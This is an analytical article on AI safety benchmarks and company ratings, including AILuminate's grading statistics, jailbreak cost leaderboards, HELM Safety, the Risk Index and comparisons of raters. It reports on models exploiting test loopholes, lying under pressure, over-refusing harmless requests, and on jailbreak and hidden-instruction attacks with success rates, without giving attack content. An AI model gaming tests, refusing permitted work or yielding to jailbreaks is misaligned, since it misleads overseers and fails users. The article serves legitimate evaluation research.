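| 0.25% | 3.2 | Poor |

Ghosh and colleagues expect this to raise the standard over time. Nobody has to negotiate a new threshold whenever the technology improves, but grades from different versions are not comparable. A chatbot whose grade drops from Very Good to Good between versions may not have changed. MLCommons therefore requires anyone who publishes results from a withdrawn version to declare them obsolete.

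### Measuring one violation in a thousand

Excellent is the only grade with a fixed threshold, a violation limit of 0.1%. MLCommons set it beyond what current systems achieve to encourage progress, and no system received an Excellent at launch. The limit allows 12 violations across the whole test but only one in the roughly 1,000 prompts for a single hazard, so luck has a large effect on hazard grades.

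If a chatbot's true violation rate is *r* and the prompts are independent, the chance that it has at most one violation in 1,000 is approximately

*P* = e^(−1000*r*) × (1 + 1000*r*).

| True violation rate | Chance of an Excellent in one hazard |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.2% | 41% |
| 0.3% | 20% |

A chatbot that breaks the standard three times as often as the threshold allows would get an Excellent in one test out of five, and one that exactly meets the threshold would miss the grade about a quarter of the time. Even a chatbot with no violations in 1,000 prompts could have a true violation rate of up to about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. MLCommons would need about 3,000 prompts per hazard, with no violations, to show that the rate was below 0.1%.

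The overall grade is much more reliable. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.2% would have 12 or fewer violations in 12,000 prompts only about once in 200 tests.

Small samples also make the other hazard grades less certain. Suppose the chatbot has 8 violations in one hazard (0.8%) and the reference has 20 (2%). If the two results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for their ratio is about 0.18 to 0.90, which includes both Very Good and Good. For the whole test, with 96 and 240 violations, the interval is about 0.32 to 0.51.

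### When the evaluators are wrong

Ghosh and colleagues think that mistakes by the evaluators are the largest source of error, ahead of the choice of prompts and the chatbot's own randomness. They designed the ensemble to miss few violations, and acknowledge that it therefore has a high false-unsafe rate, meaning it often labels acceptable responses unsafe. They do not give a percentage in the text. However, they report in an appendix checklist that the evaluator reliably achieves a low false reject rate, which is another name for the false-unsafe rate.

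False alarms may make the Excellent grade impossible to earn. If the ensemble wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable responses, a chatbot that never broke the standard would still have a measured violation rate of 1%, ten times the limit for Excellent. For such a chatbot to have a good chance of an Excellent, the ensemble would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand acceptable responses. Its designers call its false-unsafe rate high, so the rate is probably not that low.

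For the other grades, they argue that the reference system suffers from the same false alarms, which greatly reduces their effect. The errors do not cancel completely, though. Suppose that the ensemble catches every violation but wrongly condemns 1% of acceptable responses:

| | True rate | Measured rate | True ratio and grade | Measured ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 1.99% | 1 | 1 |
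| Safer chatbot | 0.2% | 1.20% | 0.2, Very Good | 0.6, Good |
| Less safe chatbot | 4% | 4.96% | 4, Poor | 2.5, Fair |

False alarms push both chatbots' ratios towards 1, so the safer chatbot looks less safe than it is and the other looks safer. The calculation also assumes that the ensemble makes mistakes equally often for every system, though the appendix lists the possibility that its error rate varies between systems.

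MLCommons' question-and-answer page *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* assures developers that the test has enough prompts to limit the impact of false judgements. Random mistakes do average out over many prompts, but if the ensemble tends to be too strict, it will be just as strict after 12,000 prompts as after 100.

Ghosh and colleagues also use the two kinds of mistake to calculate an error band for each score. They say that a band can span several grades and that it widens as a system's violation rate rises. The launch list shows one grade per system, with a general warning about uncertainty further down the page.

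### Grades since 2024

The first results, for 15 systems, are now mainly of historical interest:

| Grade | Systems, December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, and Mistral Large and Ministral 8B with an output filter |
| Fair | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B without the filter |
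| Poor | OLMo 7B |

OLMo's Poor grade is weak evidence about commercial chatbots. MLCommons included OLMo, an older model from a nonprofit, to show how difficult the test is for a system whose developers had done less to optimise it for safety.

The French results cover only three systems, two of which received different grades than in English. Gemma 2 9B fell from Very Good in English to Good in French, while Mistral Large with its output filter rose from Good to Very Good. Readers cannot tell from the grades whether Mistral's system broke the standard less often in French or the reference system broke it more often.

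At the launch, insideHPC reported that French, Chinese and Hindi versions would follow in early 2025. The Hindi version is still in development. The Chinese version is a demonstration, version 0.5, in which MLCommons graded 15 anonymous systems: three Very Good, ten Good and two Fair. The English and French benchmark is now at version 1.1, although the results pages are still labelled 1.0. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 use the same grade thresholds.

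MLCommons also lists three systems that qualified for inclusion but are missing from the results because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave them out: xAI's Grok 3 preview, Tencent's Hunyuan TurboS and NVIDIA's adapted version of Llama 3.3. If developers that expect a poor grade are more likely to opt out, the published grades make the industry look safer than it is.

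Translating the benchmark does not adapt it to different cultural norms. The prompts and the guidelines for judging responses reflect American norms, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, and MLCommons applies the same safety policies in every language. In *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026), MLCommons described how models tend to give better answers about the Global North, and planned to release a separate text-and-image benchmark for culturally specific risks in summer 2026.

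### One prompt at a time

A single question and answer cannot show whether a chatbot becomes easier to manipulate over a long conversation. MLCommons chose to test single exchanges because they allow a precise assessment of immediate hazards, and has left longer conversations for later versions. *Proprietary Problems*, a report by Cisco, which sells AI security products, gives success rates for single-prompt and multi-turn attacks that differ by more than 15 percentage points for eight of 15 models. Some models resisted attacks better in longer conversations, and others worse.

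The prompts are also fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the model. Ghosh and colleagues say an expert who did this would get far more violations. A French company, PRISM Eval, tested this for MLCommons by repeatedly optimising prompts against a model, and raised the prompts' success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

MLCommons has since added a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The benchmark first grades a system on the 1,200 public AILuminate prompts, then applies jailbreaks and grades it again on the same scale. MLCommons calls the difference the "Resilience Gap".

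MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* grades 39 anonymous systems. Without jailbreak attacks, three were graded Very Good and none Excellent. Under attack, none was graded above Good. The attacks lowered the grades of 35 systems, 29 by one grade and six by two. Five of those six fell from Good to Poor, and the other fell from Very Good to Fair.

Four systems kept their grades, but MLCommons says that none of the 39 had a jailbreak score equal to its safety rating. This is possible because each grade covers a wide range of violation rates. Good runs from 7.7% to 23.1% on the published scale, so a system whose rate doubled from 10% to 20% would keep its grade, but one whose rate rose from 7% to 8% would drop a grade.

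### What counts as Good

If Good covers 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate on this scale, the reference rate must be about 15.4%. A system that breaks the standard in more than one response in five can therefore be graded Good. Some of those violations may be false alarms, but few people would guess from the word "Good" that the rate could be so high.

Peter Mattson, one of the three chairs of the AILuminate working group, wanted grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with", according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). Ghosh and colleagues intended the top-level grade to help people decide, for example, whether to buy or release a system. The grade shows only how the system compares with the best small models that anyone can download.

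MLCommons describes Good on the same page as both a competitive level of safety and the minimum acceptable level. These are different standards, because a system can be competitive without being acceptable if all the others are unacceptable too.

MLCommons defends relative grades as a measure of what is possible with current technology. If a small, freely available model can achieve a low violation rate, a large company has little excuse for a higher one. This is a good defence when a buyer is choosing between chatbots, but someone deciding whether to offer any chatbot to vulnerable users needs to know the actual violation rate, preferably with an estimate of how many flagged violations are false alarms.

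The benchmark also does not measure whether a chatbot is useful. One that refused every request would break no rules, so it would get the highest grade unless false alarms counted against it. MLCommons acknowledges this possibility but believes such systems are outliers, and they probably are rare, because few people would use them. However, a chatbot may also avoid violations because it does not understand the request. In an MLCommons pilot with images, some open models seemed to be "safe by accident" in this way. A more capable successor with the same safeguards could therefore get a worse grade.

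### Equal counts for unequal harms

Every violation counts equally towards the overall grade. If a chatbot tells someone when and where to vote without adding a disclaimer, that counts as much as giving someone instructions for making nerve gas.

Suppose two chatbots each have 96 violations, the first all for missing disclaimers and the second all for help with weapons. Both have an overall violation rate of 0.8%, so both are graded Very Good if the reference rate is 2%. But the second chatbot violated the standard in 9.6% of its responses to weapons prompts. If the reference rate for that hazard is also 2%, the chatbot's rate is 4.8 times the reference rate, and its weapons grade is Poor.

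The separate hazard grades therefore show the difference, and MLCommons encourages experts to use them because different products have different risks. Weighting some hazards more heavily would make the overall grade more informative, but MLCommons would then have to decide how many missing disclaimers are as bad as one recipe for a weapon. It makes such decisions by consensus in a working group of companies, universities and nonprofits, whose members might never agree.

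For now, each hazard makes up a twelfth of the overall rate, because each has 1,000 prompts. Ghosh and colleagues define risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, and say that the list of hazards is not meant for assessing the risk of actual harm. AILuminate's overall grade measures how often a system breaks the rules, which is only part of its risk. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that future versions could replace the yes-or-no judgement with a graded one, which would distinguish a minor lapse from a serious one within the same hazard.

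### Graded companies in the consortium

MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose people have taken part in the working group. Mattson works for Google. Launch sponsors could also choose to have their systems included. Companies that helped define violations therefore received grades for how well their systems avoid them.

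MLCommons replies that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that it defines its tests through an open process, and that several outside suppliers write the prompts. It also sees little long-term incentive to cheat. The working group also includes universities and critics of the industry, such as SaferAI. A benchmark developed without the companies would draw on less technical expertise, and the companies might be less willing to accept its results.

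All three launch grades below Good went to systems from Mistral and the nonprofit behind OLMo, neither of which is on the list of participants. These grades do not show whether there was bias, because they have other good explanations. MLCommons chose OLMo because it was less safe, and Mistral's models rose to Good when MLCommons tested them with the recommended filter.

MLCommons has to keep secret the official prompts, the choice of evaluators and the way it combines their verdicts, to stop developers from gaming the test. This makes it hard for outsiders to check for subtler bias. An independent auditor with confidential access could check whether the ensemble makes more mistakes with some companies' models than with others.

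The official prompts are not completely secret from developers, because MLCommons has to send them to a company's own servers to test a model that is available only there. MLCommons warns that recorded prompts could end up in training data, which would improve a model's score more than its safety. It holds new prompts in reserve to detect this. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) traces its catalogue of such problems to AILuminate's predecessor, whose designers worried that it could give people a false sense of safety.

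Developers can also take an online practice test before the official one. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, it uses the private evaluators with 12,000 practice prompts, so a company can estimate its grade quite accurately in advance. This helps developers find and fix real problems, but it also lets them keep adjusting a system until it scores well with those evaluators. MLCommons forbids some obvious shortcuts, such as training a system to refuse to discuss the hazard topics, and can permanently ban systems that break its rules.

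## Counted indicators, benchmark averages and attack costs

MLCommons uses secret prompts, evaluator models and a reference system to produce one grade. Other publishers use simpler methods to produce a single figure. Some count the indicators a company meets, and others average existing test results. FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates how much money an attacker would need to defeat a model's safeguards.

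### One point per disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the indicators into three domains. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, and 36 downstream indicators cover how people use it and with what effects. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. The researchers contact the companies, which can clarify their practices or publish more information.

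Every indicator is worth one point, so a company loses as much for not disclosing how it protects its model against theft as for not disclosing how much water the final training run used. Twenty indicators concern training data, so a company that publishes nothing about its data can score at most 80.

Yes-or-no scoring also doesn't show how far a company falls short. A company whose answer narrowly misses the standard gets the same zero as one that publishes nothing, whereas SaferAI's seven-step scale would separate them. But counting leaves less to the rater's judgement, though someone still has to decide whether a disclosure is sufficient.

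Sometimes the choice of weights has little effect on the ranking. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, as well as others that OpenAI didn't. The two exceptions were a reward programme for finding flaws in the model and a policy on keeping and deleting user data. OpenAI could score higher only if a publisher gave those two indicators more combined weight than all the indicators that only Anthropic satisfied.

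### Three editions and a fall of 17 points

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers collected the evidence on six |

The third edition was still the latest when Exame covered it in October 2026. Its average appears as 40 in the paper's abstract and 41 on Stanford CRFM's website, but both figures come from 40.69.

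Scores rose in 2024 on the same 100 indicators, but the researchers collected evidence differently. Companies could put new information in their reports, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the 21-point gain. This was real progress, since the public learned things it had not known, but companies disclosed them because the researchers asked.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because that edition was the first to change the original indicators (Stanford University, 2025). The researchers merged some old indicators and made others more demanding. For example, one indicator that requires a taxonomy of the risks a developer considered replaced two that required it to define and describe risks. A company that published the same documents in both years could therefore lose points.

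The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were added, and five companies from 2024 were no longer included. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and the group averages in the paper imply a combined score of about 59 for Alibaba and DeepSeek. The four newcomers averaged about 22, and the nine returning companies about 49. Without the newcomers, the average would have fallen by about 9 points instead of 17.

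Some returning companies did much worse than others:

| | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Wan and colleagues found that companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain part of its fall from 55 to 18. It can't explain the whole fall, because Anthropic also stopped submitting a report and lost only 5 points.

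Some companies withdrew information. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Scoring one year's evidence on both lists of indicators could have shown how common this was. Statistical offices do something similar when they change the basket of goods in a price index. Without this overlap, a reader can say that disclosure is low and that some companies have become less open, but not that transparency fell by 17 points.

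### Averages of existing tests

HELM Safety, from the same Stanford centre, averages scores from five tests that other researchers wrote. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (*HELM Safety*, 2024) chose the tests to cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. In four of them, two AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each score a response, and the benchmark takes the mean. The fifth, BBQ, is multiple choice. The final score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

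On 31 May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max led the models on the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet with 0.98, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are the results for GPT-5.5 and two lower-scoring models:

| | What the test checks | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Plainly harmful requests | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
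| BBQ | Questions that invite a stereotype | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Testers' attempts to provoke harm | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Published average | | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Average of all five | | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Average without BBQ | | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Gemini's published average leaves out its zero on BBQ, with good reason. Each BBQ question offers three answers, so guessing would earn about a third, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed 0.96 for Gemini 2.5 Pro half a year earlier. The zero probably means that something went wrong in the test, such as answers in a format that the scoring did not accept. But Mistral's average includes its BBQ score of 0.14, which is also well below guessing. The published gap between the two models' averages is 0.20. It would be less than 0.1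 if both BBQ scores were counted or both were left out.

Kaiyom and colleagues warned in 2024 that the best models' high scores pointed to saturation, meaning a test is too easy to tell them apart. Stanford AIMS Lab now lists *HarmBench*, *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team* as saturated. HarmBench is saturated partly because HELM Safety sends the HarmBench requests unchanged, whereas the original test disguises them with 16 attack methods. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried one automated attack method on nine models, scores fell by 26% on average, and GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third place to sixth.

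AIR-Bench, another benchmark on Stanford's platform, is broader. It has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. The score is the share of requests that a model appropriately refuses. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 led on 31 May with 0.94, and Mistral Large 3 came last with 0.40. The institute's sheet gives Gemini an average of 0.77, but the model's scores in the benchmark's four areas run from 0.81 to 0.85. An average cannot be lower than the lowest score it includes, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

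The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, tests behaviour as well as refusals. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains its Risk Index, the average of six tests on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. The tests measure:

- how often a model answers hazardous questions about virology;
- whether attackers can turn an AI agent against its instructions;
- overconfidence on difficult academic questions;
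- lying under pressure;
- deception in text-based games;
- harmful actions in text-based adventure games.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score on the institute's sheet in May 2026, 34.8. Mistral Large 3 had the worst, 69.3.

Each test makes up a sixth of the index, but the tests on which models' scores differ most have the most influence on the ranking. The eight models' scores on virology range from 42.3 to 100, which can move a model's average by almost 10 points. Their scores on deception in games range only from 52 to 66.1, which can move it by little more than 2 points. The tests with the most influence are not necessarily those that measure the worst dangers.

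Missing results can also affect the ranking. Qwen has no score for attacks on agents, so its 56.3 is the average of five tests. That puts it ahead of Gemini, at 57.7, but it would fall behind if it scored above 64.5 on the missing test, as five of the other seven models did.

### Would refusing everything score well?

AIR-Bench has the same weakness as AILuminate, in that a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. HELM Safety has some protection against this, because such a model would get full marks on three tests but zero on BBQ and partial marks on XSTest, which penalises refusing harmless questions such as how to kill a computer process. With half marks on XSTest, its average would be 0.70, slightly above Mistral's. If its BBQ score were left out of the average, as Gemini's was, the average would be 0.88, higher than Gemini's.

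GLM 5.1 may be a mild case of the problem. It has the best score on AIR-Bench but the lowest of the eight models on XSTest, at 0.46. A model can also lose marks on XSTest by complying with harmful requests, so this score alone does not prove that GLM is too cautious. Somebody choosing a model for a hospital or school would still want to see both scores.

A model that refused every request would probably also do well on the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index. It would give no virology advice, tell no lies and follow no attacker's instructions, though its confidence on the academic questions could not be measured. The centre also publishes capability rankings, where such a model would come last, so anyone who looked at both would easily spot the problem.

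### Safety scores that rise with capability

A more capable model can score better on a safety test even if its developer has done nothing new for safety. Researchers can check for this by scoring many models on the safety test and on general capability tests, then calculating the correlation. If the correlation is close to 1, the safety test adds little information, and a company could present general capability gains as progress on safety. The Future of Life Institute, citing a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, calls this practice "safetywashing". It values the Center for AI Safety's six tests because their correlation with general capabilities is low.

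When the dashboard launched in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on capability but came ninth on the Risk Index. Claude Opus 4.5 came first on the Risk Index with 33.6, and its successor Opus 4.7 scored slightly worse in May 2026. These results cover too few models to establish a correlation, but they show that the most capable model is not always the safest.

Miscalibration, the difference between how confident a model is and how often it is right, may be closer to a measure of capability than the other five tests. A model that is 90% confident and right 10% of the time has an error of 80 points. If a later version is just as confident but right half the time, its error falls to 40 points because it is more knowledgeable, even though it is no more honest about its limits. BBQ has a similar weakness, because a model must understand the passage to choose the right answer.

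A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. If better understanding really does lead to fewer harmful answers, users benefit whatever the cause, but it is a mistake to credit the developer's safety work for it. A low correlation is not enough to make a test good, since random scores would also be unrelated to capability. Someone still has to show that the test predicts harm outside the test.

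None of these average refusal rates accounts for the quality of a model's answers either. Two models may answer the same share of hazardous virology questions, but the more capable one gives better answers and is therefore more dangerous.

### Pricing a safeguard

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. It reports results in dollars, which readers unfamiliar with benchmarks can understand. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the researchers ran the same automated attacks on four models, using several hundred thousand prompts in all. The prompts asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

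| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber attacks; $58 for one that worked in every area |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000; none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000; none found |

The simplest estimate divides what FAR.AI spent on a model by the number of jailbreaks found. This is not enough, according to the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and many of those found may be variants of each other. If researchers spend $900 before the first success and another $100 on 99 variants of it, the average cost is $10 per jailbreak, but an attacker starting from nothing would have had to spend $900. FAR.AI therefore also estimates the cost of finding one jailbreak.

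Neither estimate is exact when the researchers find no jailbreak. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, so the leaderboard cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is better protected.

The figures also depend on an automated evaluator that classifies responses as harmful or not. When people checked a sample from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the evaluator had missed 21 of 85 harmful responses, or 25%. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would appear to work on about 75% of them, which is the threshold for a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI may therefore have missed some jailbreaks, and Gemini may be cheaper to break than the table suggests. The reviewers found no harmful responses in samples from the older models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so they could not estimate how often the evaluator misses harmful responses from those models.

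FAR.AI describes its results as a floor. Its researchers held some attacks back, and the headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise in jailbreaking increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The price reflects how hard it is to find an attack with FAR.AI's tools, not what one would sell for. It presumably also includes the developer's charges for using the model, so a price cut could make a model look easier to break even if its safeguards had not changed.

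### The weakest model

FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the models' combined security depends greatly on the weakest one within reach. An average would therefore be misleading. If breaking Gemini costs $300, Grok $58 and the two strongest models $14,000 each, the mean overall cost for the four is about $7,100. Doubling the cost of breaking one of the strongest models would raise the mean to about $10,600, but the attacker could still break Grok for $58.

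This differs from the weakest-criterion rule for grading one company, because a company can improve its own weakest criterion but Anthropic cannot fix Grok's safeguards. To address this, FAR.AI publishes the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that every frontier model should withstand. It includes only attacks that other developers already run defences against. SaferAI's peer ceiling uses the same reasoning, but FAR.AI's evidence is stronger because it concerns defences in use rather than written commitments.

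The argument assumes that the models are close substitutes. If the cheapest model to break is much less capable than the best one, an attacker gains less from breaking it, and strong safeguards on the best model still prevent some harm. The assumption seems fair for the four frontier models FAR.AI tested, but the available model with the weakest safeguards may not be among them. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their frontier models, and the Future of Life Institute found no safeguards in them that resist tampering.

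### What each figure leaves out

The three methods would score the same failure very differently. Suppose a developer's safeguards against requests for biological weapons stop working. The company's transparency score would stay the same, because that index counts only what the company discloses. A model that went from refusing every hazardous virology question to answering them all would lose 16.7 points on the Center for AI Safety's index, but it could regain them with better scores on games and academic questions. FAR.AI's estimate of the attack cost in that area could fall from over $14,000 to a few dollars.

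If the chatbot instead begins to encourage users to harm themselves, FAR.AI's figure doesn't change. The model's HELM Safety score could fall, but only one of its five tests, SimpleSafetyTests, which covers self-harm, would measure the failure directly. The company's transparency index score might even rise if it published a report of the incident.

Publishers could avoid some of these losses. They could award partial points in a counting index, though raters would then have to judge how close each disclosure came to the standard. They could give hazardous virology more weight than adventure games in an average. Extending a dollar figure to lying or encouragement of self-harm is harder, because these often involve no attacker whose costs anyone could estimate.

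Gray Swan, an AI security startup, publishes separate measures in natural units. According to UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Gray Swan's tracker covers 17 measures. One is the probability that at least one of 15 attacks with hidden instructions succeeds. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, 2.3%, and an Nvidia model the worst, 94.3%. Another is how often a model exploits loopholes in a test to score well without doing the task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result, 62.8%. A single figure for Google would have to average the two Gemini models' results or leave one out.

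## Why ratings of the same companies disagree

The price of breaking a model's safeguards and the number of disclosures a company makes measure different things, so they may rank companies differently. SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch have more in common, because all three grade how well a company manages severe risks. In July 2025 they graded five of the same companies within a few weeks of each other. Semafor reported that SaferAI and the institute released their results on the same day.

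The Future of Life Institute printed SaferAI's scores of 24 June in its own report, and Stein-Perlman's scorecard was up to date as of 13 July. These are the scores, with each company's rank among the five in brackets:

| | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36% (1) | 2.64 (1) | 27% (1) |
| OpenAI | 34% (2) | 2.10 (2) | 17% (3) |
| Meta | 26% (3) | 1.06 (5) | 5% (4) |
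| Google DeepMind | 22% (4) | 1.76 (3) | 21% (2) |
| xAI | 19% (5) | 1.23 (4) | 3% (5) |

The Kendall rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. A pair of companies matches if both rankings put the same company ahead, and is reversed if they put different companies ahead. The correlation is the number of matching pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and opposite rankings score −1.

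Five companies make ten pairs. SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI, and the institute put Meta behind both. The other eight pairs match, so the correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. AI Lab Watch also has two reversed pairs with each of the other ratings, so all three correlations are 0.6. Only three pairs are in dispute, and each publisher is outvoted on one of them:

| Pair | SaferAI's leader | The institute's leader | AI Lab Watch's leader |
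|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | OpenAI | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | Meta | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Meta and xAI | Meta | xAI | Meta |

With only five companies, 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those are at least this close to any given ranking, so two random rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the time.

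A rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored five companies between 0.98 and 1.17, and a reversal between any two of them would count as much as one between the best and the worst. By July 2026 the panel had moved Meta well ahead of xAI. Between the institute's July ranking and SaferAI's from March 2026, only Meta and Google DeepMind are still reversed, and the correlation is 0.8.

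### Lessons from sustainability ratings

Economists have studied the same problem in ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance record. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six rating agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. (These are ordinary correlations between scores, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.6 above.)

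"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" sorts the rating agencies' indicators into common categories and divides the disagreement between agencies into three parts. Measurement, where agencies score the same thing differently, accounted for 56% of the disagreement. Scope, where one agency counts something that another leaves out, accounted for 38%. Weight, where agencies disagree about how much each thing matters, accounted for only 6%.

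They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced its scores in particular categories.

Three ratings of five AI companies are too few to calculate such percentages, but the publishers release enough of their scores to show which causes affect the disputed pairs.

### Different criteria

Stelling and colleagues discuss why SaferAI ranks Meta above Google DeepMind when AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. (Stein-Perlman's July scorecard gave Google DeepMind 21%.) Stelling and colleagues say they score only explicit commitments in the companies' frameworks, while other raters also count things like research and model cards. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring after release, and Google DeepMind's has more wording that leaves the company discretion. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the ratings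 complement each other.

Scope does explain most of this gap. Multiplying the difference between the two companies in each of Stein-Perlman's categories by the category's weight gives:

| AI Lab Watch category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Contribution to the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Preventing scheming (models that fake good behaviour to gain power) | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
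| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |

Risk assessment and safety research, which SaferAI counts only where a framework commits the company to them, make up 11.5 of the 16.4 points.

Weights cannot explain the gap, because Google DeepMind beats Meta in all seven categories and would stay ahead under any weights Stein-Perlman chose. No weights could put Meta ahead in the institute's July 2025 domain scores either. Google DeepMind led in five domains, and almost half of its total lead came from Information Sharing, where it scored 3.0 and Meta scored 1.0. The two companies tied at 1.5 in the sixth domain, Safety Frameworks, which covers the same ground as SaferAI's rating.

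SaferAI's earlier ratings also suggest that scores depend on which documents a rater counts. In October 2024, when SaferAI still counted all public documents, Google DeepMind's score was twice Meta's, according to Semafor. The next year SaferAI counted only the frameworks, and Meta scored higher. Companies had written new frameworks in the meantime, so the change in scope may not be the only cause.

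Google DeepMind responded that the 2025 ratings did not take all of its safety efforts into account. SaferAI leaves some of those efforts out on purpose.

Scope also explains why only the Future of Life Institute put xAI ahead of Meta. In its index, xAI scored zero for risk assessment, 1.0 behind Meta, but was 1.0 ahead in governance and 1.3 ahead in information sharing. The governance domain then included lobbying, for which SaferAI has no criterion. The institute's reviewers gave lobbying a lot of weight. They credited Elon Musk for supporting SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, and marked Meta down for lobbying against regulation.

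The order of these two companies also depended on the weights. Meta would have finished ahead of xAI if risk assessment had counted for more than about 29% of the total instead of a sixth.

### Different scores and weights for the same documents

For the Safety Frameworks domain of its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers SaferAI's criteria, scores and weights for the five frameworks, so differences in scope don't explain why the two ratings disagree. SaferAI scored Meta at 26%, Google DeepMind at 22% and xAI at 19%, but the reviewers' grades for each company averaged 1.5, a D+. The institute attributes the differences to the weights its reviewers used.

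One reviewer emphasised risk treatment and governance, on the grounds that if nobody has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". Reweighting SaferAI's own scores shows what this would do:

| Weights for identification, analysis, treatment and governance | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% (SaferAI's) | 25.8 | 21.8 | 19.3 |
| 10%, 10%, 40%, 40% | 20.5 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
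| 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% | 17.0 | 19.5 | 20.5 |

The second set of weights produces almost exactly the panel's tie, and the third reverses SaferAI's order, so the institute's explanation is possible. But the institute describes this emphasis for only one reviewer, and the reviewers did not have to accept SaferAI's scores.

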